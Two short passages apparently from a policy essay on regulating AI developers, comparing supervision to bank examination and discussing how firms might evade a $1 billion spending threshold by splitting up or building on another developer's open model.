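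Supervising companies closely would take many people. Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that regulators see hundreds of figures from each bank every quarter. No AI developer faces anything similar. Far fewer people could supervise five or ten developers, but they would need to understand the training and testing well enough to challenge what the companies tell them.

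Companies might try to stay below the $1 billion spending limit by splitting up. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could deal with this, as they do when firms use subsidiaries to avoid banking or labour law. They admit that they have no very good answer to dangerous models from smaller developers. A company can also build on another developer's model, as Cursor did when it based Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A firm that did the same on a modest budget could update a capable model several times a day without reaching the limit.
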